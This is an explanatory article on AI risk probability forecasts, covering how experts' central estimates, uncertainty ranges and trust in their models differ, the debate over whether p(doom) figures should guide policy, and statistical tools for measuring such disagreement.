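# Disagreement about best guesses and disagreement about uncertainty in AI risk forecasts

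## What experts can disagree about when they forecast AI risk

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some specified harm by some date. The best-known forecasts concern the deaths of a large share of humanity, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People in the AI industry call such an estimate a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. AI has never caused any of these harms, so forecasters cannot count past cases as an insurer counts car accidents. They reason from arguments, analogies and trends in what AI systems can do, and people who have studied the subject for years give answers that differ by a factor of ten, a hundred or more.

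Two estimates from 2026 show how much forecasts can differ. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, in a post that Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of specialists a related question about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as an AI-caused event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median (middle) answer was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

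The difference between the questions Hubinger and the panel answered does not explain the gap between their forecasts. An event that kills everyone within ten years also kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. Anyone who puts the chance of AI causing extinction by 2036 above 10% must also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 above 10%. The panel's median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2%.

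Individual answers vary even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and, near the other end, the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave answers from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

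### Probabilities and distributions

A forecast of whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2050 is a single number between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who answers 2% considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of fifty. The outcome will be weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If 2050 passes without a catastrophe, forecasters who answered 2% and forecasters who answered 10% will both have thought that outcome likely.

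Other questions are about a quantity, such as a date or a number of deaths. A full answer is the forecaster's probability distribution over all the values the quantity could take. Since nobody can write down a probability for every possible year, researchers usually ask for a few quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability, such as 25%. The 50% quantile is the median, so the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to land above it as below it.

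One round of the institute's panel included both sorts of question. Researchers first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert answered 80%. The researchers then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts typically gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

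The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. A forecaster who held exactly these views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, not 50%.

An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, illustrates the mean and the variance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each name five years in which some AI milestone might arrive, and each considers their own five years equally likely.

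| Forecaster | Five equally likely years | Median | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2031, 2033, 2035, 2037, 2039 | 2035 | 2035 | 8 |
| Ben | 2051, 2053, 2055, 2057, 2059 | 2055 | 2055 | 8 |
| Cleo | 2028, 2031, 2035, 2045, 2086 | 2035 | 2045 | 453.2 |

The median is the middle year, and the mean is the sum of the years divided by five. The variance measures how widely the years scatter. It is the average of the squared distances of the years from the mean. Ana's distances are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, their squares are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, and the average of the squares is 8. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in years. It is about 3 for Ana and Ben and about 21 for Cleo.

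The one very late year in Cleo's forecast makes her mean ten years later than her median. Ana and Cleo therefore have the same best guess if we use the median, but are a decade apart if we use the mean. Lopsided distributions like Cleo's are common when people forecast dates, because a milestone may be many decades away but cannot arrive before today.

### Best guess, width and trust

Two forecasters can differ in their best guess, in how wide a range of outcomes they expect, or in how much they trust the reasoning behind their answer.

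Ana and Ben are equally confident, but their best guesses, or central estimates, for when the milestone will arrive are twenty years apart. A group's between-forecaster disagreement is how far apart its members' central estimates are.

A disagreement of this kind often comes from one step of the reasoning. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist who had been highly accurate in earlier, mostly short-range tournaments) put it at 0.38%. Both groups gave roughly 90% to the arrival of "powerful AI" by 2100, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If both groups are about equally confident that the technology will arrive, almost all of the eightfold gap must come from what they expect to happen afterwards.

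Ana and Cleo both give a median of 2035, but Cleo's range is wider. Ana would be astonished if the milestone had not arrived by 2045, while Cleo would not be surprised. The width of one person's range is their within-forecaster uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, but use the terms "within-individual uncertainty" and "between-individual disagreement".

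These two terms leave out how much forecasters differ in the width of their ranges. This is disagreement about uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty itself. A panel made up entirely of Cleos would be very uncertain but would not disagree about uncertainty, since every range would be equally wide. Replacing some of the Cleos with Anas would make the panel less uncertain on average, but its members would then disagree about uncertainty a great deal.

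Disagreement about how much to trust the reasoning behind an estimate is harder to see. Suppose Ana and her colleague Dev both get five years by extending the same trend in computing power. Ana thinks the trend is a good guide, but Dev thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it has nothing to do with the milestone. He is worried about model error, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong. If Dev reports only what the trend implies, his answer is identical to Ana's and doesn't show his doubt. If he includes the doubt, his range widens and starts to look like Cleo's, though Cleo may have no particular doubts about the trend.

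When forecasters give the probability of a yes-or-no event, they can't express doubt by widening a range of outcomes, so they often express it only in a remark alongside the number. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, recently put the chance of doom at 10% to 20% but also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. LeCun's central estimate is very different from Hinton's, but he also calls any such number a wild guess.

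Some critics go further and conclude that the numbers are worthless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that averaging many baseless numbers yields one baseless number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, accepts that nobody knows an "objective" probability of doom but defends using subjective estimates to help set priorities and policy. Much of this argument is about whether the estimates can be trusted. A critic can reject every published p(doom) without having a view on whether the true figure is high or low, so recording that critic as a forecaster with a low estimate would be a mistake.

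Researchers can ask about doubt directly by requesting an interval around the probability. Kauk asked 241 large language models (the type of AI system behind chatbots) for a best estimate of existential risk and a 90% interval around it. The top of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the medium setting, while the best estimate barely moved. Kauk cautions that a model's outputs are not beliefs. The pattern is still useful to remember when reading human forecasts, because anyone who recorded only the best estimates would have missed the change in the interval.

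### Different questions under one name

Some forecasters appear to disagree because they have different events in mind. Scribner points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a widely repeated estimate of up to 25%. Scribner describes it as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes the 25% as the chance of human extinction. A reader who sees both descriptions could easily count them as two opinions.

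Forecasts differ even in what they count as a "catastrophe". For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it means the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, which reports a study of 272 experts, it means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The same person could, without contradiction, give a 10% chance to a catastrophe in this looser sense and 0.3% to one in the panel's sense.

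Deadlines cause as much trouble as definitions. The 2023 survey question that produced answers from 0% to 100% was about "future AI advances" and had no end date, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next thirty years and another of the next thousand. Deadlines can also change when someone repeats a forecast. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly, but a few lines later gives the same estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is a much stronger claim.

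### What would settle each kind of difference

It matters which of these differences is present, because each needs a different remedy. When people have understood a question differently, researchers can easily fix this by writing out the event and the deadline in full and asking again, and any gap that remains between the answers is a real disagreement.

When experts' best guesses differ, they need evidence on the point they disagree about. 80,000 Hours describes some possible points of disagreement from the tournament. Sceptics tended to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient, while concerned experts expected more abrupt shifts. The groups also disagreed about whether humanity can coordinate to regulate AI. At least some of these beliefs about the world have consequences that people can observe within a few years.

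More evidence about the likeliest date would do little to settle Ana and Cleo's disagreement, since they already agree on that date. They disagree about how far off such forecasts tend to be. The natural test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for a hundred quantities and only sixty of the true values fall inside, the ranges are too narrow. However, measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe. Researchers can check forecasters on nearer and more ordinary questions, but then they have to assume that the skill carries over to rare events decades away.

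When people disagree about how much to trust a model, as Ana and Dev do, they can test it. They can give it only the data available ten years ago and see whether it would have forecast the present, or vary its inputs within reason and see how much the answer changes. They can also build a second model on different assumptions and compare the results.

Using the wrong remedy for a disagreement wastes effort. For example, two forecasters may both pass every calibration test on short-range questions and still give very different probabilities of extinction, because the tests didn't cover the belief they disagree about.

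### Whom the studies ask

Researchers have put these questions to several groups, and each has an obvious strength and an obvious weakness.

AI researchers, usually people who publish at the leading AI conferences, know the technology best, but forecasting it is a different skill. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, a large survey of AI researchers concedes that subject-matter experts "have been observed to perform poorly" as forecasters. Safety specialists study how AI could cause a catastrophe and have usually thought about the question for longer than anyone else. They are also self-selected, since someone who considers the danger negligible is unlikely to make a career of studying it.

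Superforecasters have the best evidence of general forecasting skill, but they earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and few of those questions were about events with a probability well under 1%. Economists and policy researchers contribute knowledge of how quickly societies adopt and regulate new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes both, alongside AI scientists and people from industry. The general public takes part mainly as a comparison.

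The word "experts" covers different people in different studies. The respondents in the 2023 survey were AI researchers, while the institute's panel includes economists. Two studies can report different "expert" medians just because their respondents come from different professions.

Since 2026 some researchers have also asked language models for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes a regularly updated forecast of catastrophic risk, using the median answer of four leading models. It reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its own forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is a good reason to take the models' forecasts seriously on ordinary questions, but it is more doubtful that their forecasts of extinction are independent of human ones. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and thinks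 the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written. Counting the models as another panel would partly count the human forecasters twice.

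## What a single probability hides

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may be confident that 10% is about right. Another may think anything from 1% to 30% is defensible and settle on 10% as a compromise. A survey that collects only one number records the same answer from both. Someone placing a single bet on the catastrophe doesn't need to know the difference, but it matters for many other uses of the number.

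### Why a single bet ignores the spread

If an urn holds 100 balls and 10 of them are red, the chance of drawing a red ball is 10%. In a second game, a fair coin decides which of two urns you draw from, one with 1 red ball in 100 and the other with 19. You don't know whether the chance of red in your urn is 1% or 19%, but your overall chance is the average of the two, which is still 10%. A ticket that pays $100 for a red ball is worth $10 in both games.

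Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper that first appeared in 1987, gives the general rule. If someone has several candidate probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for an event E, and gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one, then

P(E) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Anyone whose P(E) differs from this average is in effect quoting two prices for the same ticket, so a bettor can profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. Kyburg concludes that these "second-order" probabilities (probabilities of probabilities) add nothing to a decision beyond what the average already provides. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, also from 1987, adds that no bet on a single event can reveal whether a rational person has one urn or two in mind. Many people do prefer the urn whose contents they know, but Friedman and Zeckhauser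 (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, report that most decision theorists regard that preference as a mistake.

A range around the probability of a one-off event is therefore no reason to bet differently. Scott Alexander makes the same point in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. If you know that a coin is biased but don't know which way, your probability of heads is also 50%, even though you know much less about that coin.

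The spread matters once there is something to learn from, so the two games stop being equivalent after one draw. If you put the ball back and draw again from the same urn, the chance of two reds is 1% in the one-urn game and about 1.8% in the two-urn game, because drawing red the first time makes it more likely that the coin picked the redder urn.

### Thresholds

A question about catastrophe is only about whether the number of deaths will pass a threshold, here about 800 million. That threshold is 8.9 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each step of one multiplies the deaths by ten. Suppose three experts, Erin, Farid and Grace, each have a bell-shaped (normal) distribution on this scale for the deaths that AI will cause by some date.

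| Expert | Median deaths | Median on the scale | Standard deviation | Chance of under 1,000 deaths | Chance of over 1 million | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 100,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 9% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Farid | 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 25% | 37% | 10% |
| Grace | 10 million | 7 | 1.5 | 0.4% | 75% | 10% |

Erin's median is 3.9 steps below the threshold, which is 2.6 of her standard deviations, so only about 0.5% of her bell curve lies beyond the threshold. Farid has the same median but twice the standard deviation. The threshold is therefore only 1.3 standard deviations above his median, and about 10% of his curve lies beyond it. Grace also gets about 10%, but her curve is as narrow as Erin's and her median is two steps higher.

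A survey that collected only the chance of catastrophe would show Farid agreeing with Grace and disagreeing with Erin by a factor of twenty. Yet Farid and Erin have the same best guess, and Farid thinks it quite possible that AI will kill hardly anyone, which Grace considers almost impossible. Adding a question about the chance of a million deaths would distinguish Farid's view from Grace's.

Widening the curve raises the probability only because the median is below the threshold. An expert whose median was above the threshold, at a billion deaths for example, would report a lower chance of catastrophe after becoming less certain.

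The 10% also depends on the shape of the curve far from its middle. Farid's curve gives about a 5% probability to more deaths than there are people, which we have to read as extinction. Past data help little in choosing a shape. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

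### Doubt about the model

A single probability can also conceal how far the forecaster trusts the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(E) = P(E | model right) × P(model right) + P(E | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

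Suppose two experts use the same model, which gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and both think the chance would be 20% if the model were wrong. An expert who is 95% sure of the model should report 0.1% × 0.95 + 20% × 0.05, or about 1.1%. An expert who is 70% sure should report about 6.1%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of more than five even though they agree about what the model implies.

Experts can also disagree about the 20%. If the less trusting expert put the chance at only 2% if the model were wrong, their answer would drop from 6.1% to 0.7%. That is lower than the 1.1% from the colleague who trusts the model more, so a low number doesn't show that an expert trusts the model.

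Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very small risks, where its effect is largest. In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. They think one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

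One real example is a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The argument had about 30 steps and put the yearly risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. When the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean danger.

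Forecasters who doubt their models raise very low estimates and lower very high ones. If Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% came from an argument and he had not yet allowed for errors in it, a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 20% risk if it is would lower his estimate to 96%. Estimates in the middle change less, unless the forecaster strongly distrusts the model.

The formula doesn't give a value for P(E | model wrong). Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of its value even for particle accelerators, where the physics is well understood. Varying a model's uncertain inputs doesn't reveal it either, because the model's structure may be wrong. But the formula does show which evidence would make the two experts agree. If tests convinced both of them that the model was sound, both would report 0.1%.

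### Resilience

Two people who both say 10% may react very differently to the same news. Statisticians often describe this with a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which represents the beliefs of someone who has, in effect, already seen *a* positive cases and *b* negative ones. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900) both have a mean of 10%. One further positive case moves the first estimate, which is based on ten cases, to 2/11, or 18%, but moves the second, which is based on a thousand, only to 101/1001, or 10.1%.

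The fragility of a 10% estimate is not a reason to raise it. A positive case would raise the estimate to 18% and a negative case would lower it only to 9.1%, but negative cases are nine times as likely, so the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, is still 10%. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise the estimate on average should already have a higher estimate.

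Nobody will collect repeated cases of AI catastrophe, so the evidence has to be of other kinds, such as accidents, warning signs or successful safety research. Pearl's account of resilience fits such evidence better. On this account, people are unsure of a probability when they know of conditions that may well hold and would change it substantially if they did. Pearl borrows the example of a patient who is given a 10% chance of stomach cancer simply because that is the rate at the clinic. After the doctor asks many questions, the figure may still be 10%, but further questions would hardly change it, so the doctor can reasonably order an endoscopy.

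Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a case where the prospect of learning more decided the timing of a military raid. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. Obama at first asked for more evidence. By the following spring, the officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of waiting gave the occupants another chance to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed. Donskov argues more generally in a doctoral thesis that people with the same probabilities and stakes should sometimes decide differently when they can investigate further.

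But suppose the patient refuses to answer any questions. The doctor's 10% can no longer change, so it is stable on Friedman and Zeckhauser's measure, which counts only the information people can realistically obtain. Pearl objects that the doctor has no more reason for confidence than before, since all the possible explanations of the symptoms are still open. Friedman and Zeckhauser's measure is useful for deciding whether to wait, but Pearl's is better for judging how well founded the 10% is.

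### The argument that the numbers should not guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object that the published probabilities of extinction from AI are too poorly supported. Their argument starts from the view that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's number isn't one unless the forecaster can explain it.

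They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability. The first is counting past cases, which fails because nothing in the past is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent AI. The second is using a theory, as astronomers use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare huge ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good track record.

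Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule (the logarithmic score) and about a trillion under another (the Brier score). They conclude that a habit of exaggerating tiny risks can't be detected.

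This depends heavily on the setup. The two forecasters answer different questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to reveal the habit. A test using only rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because that result would have only a 5% chance if the forecasts were right. The main difficulty is finding 300 settled events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to carry over. This is again the problem of missing past cases, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger.

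They also suspect that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for forecasting 0% for an event that happens. But in a footnote they write that the rules reward reporting the mean. If a forecaster gives 90% weight to a risk of 0.1% and 10% weight to a risk of 20%, the mean is 2.1%, about twenty times the median. By Kyburg's rule, that mean is the correct price for a bet, not an exaggeration.

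### The replies

Alexander replies that people who refuse to give numbers end up making the same claims in vaguer words. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. He adds that the best forecasters are well calibrated on one-off political events. Their record is good evidence that a probability for a unique event can be meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute, but much weaker evidence that anyone's probability of AI extinction is accurate.

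Hickman (2024), writing as an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor make hidden forecasts of their own when they use words like "negligible". Hickman also values how forecasts change over time. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened. However, those forecasters had a steady supply of relevant news, and the two sides disagree about whether AI forecasters have anything similar.

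Asking people how they would update on new evidence can reveal inconsistencies that a single probability hides. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then AI enables a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, which the sceptic had given a 1% chance and the worried person 80%. Hickman supposes that the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the worried person to 10.2%. But the sceptic's estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The sceptic must either start with a higher estimate or raise it less after the attack.

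In another reply, a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can call the forecasts unreliable and also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast, with no more past cases behind it than the others. Their essay answers a related worry by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks that leaving AI development alone also imposes a risk on people has no obvious reason to accept it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues along these lines that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities. It is less convincing when it dismisses the worry that a tiny chance of a huge disaster could justify anything, because it relies on the claimed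 probabilities for AI being far from tiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject those claims.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends abandoning probabilities altogether. Instead, people should propose ideas, criticise them until only one survives, and act on that one. A government with a deadline may have to choose while several ideas still survive.

### Reporting more than one number

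In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn uses the example of a die that has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you haven't seen. The evidence for rolling a star covers one face in six, and the evidence against covers two, so a star is plausible on the other four. Based on the three faces you have seen, a reasonable probability of rolling a star is one in three.

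In the same way, an expert's 25% could mean strong evidence on both sides or almost no evidence at all. This distinction is useful even without Lohn's arithmetic, whose results depend heavily on the rules chosen. Lohn calculates a probability by comparing only the evidence for and against catastrophe, leaving out the expert's ignorance. An expert who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of no catastrophe and otherwise ignorant therefore gets a probability of 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give almost 50%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts can also give strange and conflicting results.

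Asking about resilience requires fewer new tools. A forecaster might say "10%, and after another month of research I'd expect to be somewhere between 5% and 20%". The 10% is the number needed for a bet, and the range is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness to new information. They say that AI forecasts do badly on the first two but don't assess the third, which leaves a gap in their argument. Elsewhere, they say that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. If so, waiting for better forecasts has little value, and policymakers may as well decide now with the poor ones they have. If Hickman is right that informative evidence keeps arriving, waiting and continuing to forecast are both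 more valuable. Researchers could find out who is closer to the truth by asking forecasters how much they expect their forecasts to change in a year, then asking for new forecasts a year later.

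## How to measure the two kinds of disagreement

Researchers who have a range from every forecaster usually start by averaging the forecasters' distributions into one pooled distribution. Drawing an outcome from the pool is the same as picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's distribution. The pool can be wide because individual forecasters are unsure or because they disagree with each other, and a short formula separates these two sources of spread.

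### Splitting the variance of a pool

Let forecaster i have mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and let m be the mean of the pool. The distance between an outcome x and the pool's mean has two parts:

x − m = (x − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

To get the variance, square the right-hand side and average over forecaster i's outcomes. The first part contributes vᵢ and the second contributes (mᵢ − m)². The cross-term disappears because x − mᵢ averages zero. Averaging over all the forecasters then gives the law of total variance:

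variance of the pool = average of the vᵢ + average of the (mᵢ − m)²

The first term is the average within-forecaster uncertainty, and the second is the between-forecaster disagreement. Murphy and colleagues use this formula to split the forecasts of their expert panel.

Ana and Ben each named five equally likely years for an AI milestone. Their means are 2035 and 2055, and each forecast has a variance of 8. The mean of their pool is 2045, ten years from each of their means, so its variance is 8 + 10² = 108. Their disagreement about the best guess makes up 93% of that variance. Ana and Cleo have means of 2035 and 2045 and variances of 8 and 453.2. The variance of their pool is the average of their variances, 230.6, plus 5² = 25, which comes to 255.6. Within-forecaster uncertainty makes up 90% of it.

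Only Cleo is very unsure, though that 90% could suggest that Ana is too. Neither the average variance nor the variance of the means measures disagreement about uncertainty. Suppose two equally confident forecasters have means of 2040 and 2050 and standard deviations of 5 years each. The average variance and the variance of the means are both 25, so the split is half and half. Now suppose the means are the same but the standard deviations are 1 year and 7 years, which makes one range seven times as wide as the other. The average variance is (1 + 49)/2, which is still 25, so the split doesn't change.

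*Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* (Irpino and Verde, 2011) illustrates the same problem with pulse rates. If researchers pool many readings from each of several people, shuffling the readings among them doesn't change the pool's mean or variance. The pool therefore can't show whether one person's pulse varies more than another's.

The missing quantity is inside the first term. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the average variance splits again:

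average variance = (average standard deviation)² + variance of the standard deviations

This is 25 + 0 for the equally confident pair and 16 + 9 for the other pair, where the 9 is disagreement about uncertainty. Anyone with the individual standard deviations can calculate it, but a study that publishes only the usual two-way split leaves it out.

### A distance between two forecasts

The squared Wasserstein distance compares two forecasts directly. Match each quantile of one forecast with the same quantile of the other, so that median goes with median and 90% quantile with 90% quantile, then square the gaps and average them. For forecasts with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the result is

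W² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the matched quantiles. The first term measures the difference in centre and the second the difference in spread. The third measures the difference in shape, and it is zero if one curve is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, as any two bell curves are. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula to compare models, with the labels "bias", "size" and "shape".

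The three experts, Erin, Farid and Grace, each forecast deaths from AI as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Their curves have means of 5, 5 and 7 and standard deviations of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, respectively.

| Pair | Centre | Spread | W² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin and Farid | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Erin and Grace | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Farid and Grace | 4 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

Erin differs from Farid only in spread and from Grace only in centre. Farid and Grace both put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%, but they are further apart than either is from Erin.

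Erin and Farid have equal means, so the between-forecaster term in the law of total variance is zero. All of the pool's variance therefore counts as within-forecaster uncertainty, even though their probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of twenty.

*Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts* (Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill, 2021) extends the distance to a whole group. It measures disagreement as the average squared distance between the forecasts and the distribution that is closest to them on average. For bell curves, this equals the variance of the means plus the variance of the standard deviations. For other shapes, it can be larger but not smaller. The three experts' means have a variance of 0.89 and their standard deviations have a variance of 0.5, so disagreement about uncertainty makes up 36% of the total.

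Other distances depend on how much two curves overlap, so they can't measure how far apart the curves are when there is no overlap. Ana's years end in 2039 and Ben's begin in 2051, so if Ben moved all his dates a century later, a measure of overlap would stay the same, but the Wasserstein distance would grow.

### Explaining a gap in the chance of catastrophe

W² measures the difference between whole curves, but readers of AI risk forecasts often want to know why two experts give different probabilities for one extreme outcome. We can find out by replacing the centre or spread of one expert's curve with the other's and recalculating the probability.

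If we give Erin Farid's standard deviation, her chance of catastrophe rises from 0.5% to his 9.7%. Giving her his mean instead leaves it at 0.5%, so the difference in their standard deviations explains the whole gap.

A fourth expert, Hugo, has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, both different from Erin's, and gives a 26.3% chance of catastrophe. Changing only Erin's standard deviation to Hugo's produces Farid's curve, and changing only her mean to Hugo's produces Grace's.

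| Order of the changes | Start | After the first change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, then centre | 0.5% | 9.7% | 26.3% |
| Centre, then spread | 0.5% | 10.3% | 26.3% |

Whichever change we make second adds more percentage points, about 16 against 9 or 10 for the first. A fair way to divide the credit is to average the two orders, which gives 12.6 points to spread and 13.2 to centre. But in relative terms the first change has the larger effect, since it multiplies the probability by more than twenty and the second multiplies it by less than three. A study that attributes the increase to spread and centre should therefore report the results for both orders.

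Swapping also reveals differences that cancel out. Farid would give 26.3% with Grace's centre and 0.5% with her spread. His probability is almost the same as Grace's only because the two differences change it in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts.

### Why the variance split misleads for yes-or-no events

Suppose half of a group puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the other half puts it at 0.12%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, so we might expect disagreement to account for most of the variance.

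We can apply the law of total variance by counting the outcome as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a probability p then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). For forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the variances are 0.16 and 0.0012, which average 0.0806. The two means are each 0.0994 from the pool's mean of 0.1006, so the variance of the means is 0.0099. The total variance is the sum of these two parts, 0.0905, and disagreement between the forecasters' means accounts for only 11% of it.

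The arithmetic is right, but the first term no longer measures how sure forecasters are of their probabilities. A forecaster who is sure that 20% is right has a variance of 0.16, and so does one who picked 20% as a rough compromise, because the variance of a yes-or-no event depends only on its probability.

The effect is larger for rarer events. If half of the group said 1% and the other half said 0.001%, a thousandfold difference, disagreement would make up 0.5% of the variance. A low share of disagreement on a question about extinction is therefore no evidence that the experts agree. Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that similar splits exist for a family of uncertainty measures that covers both discrete and continuous outcomes. But we can't use any of these measures to infer how firmly a forecaster holds a single probability.

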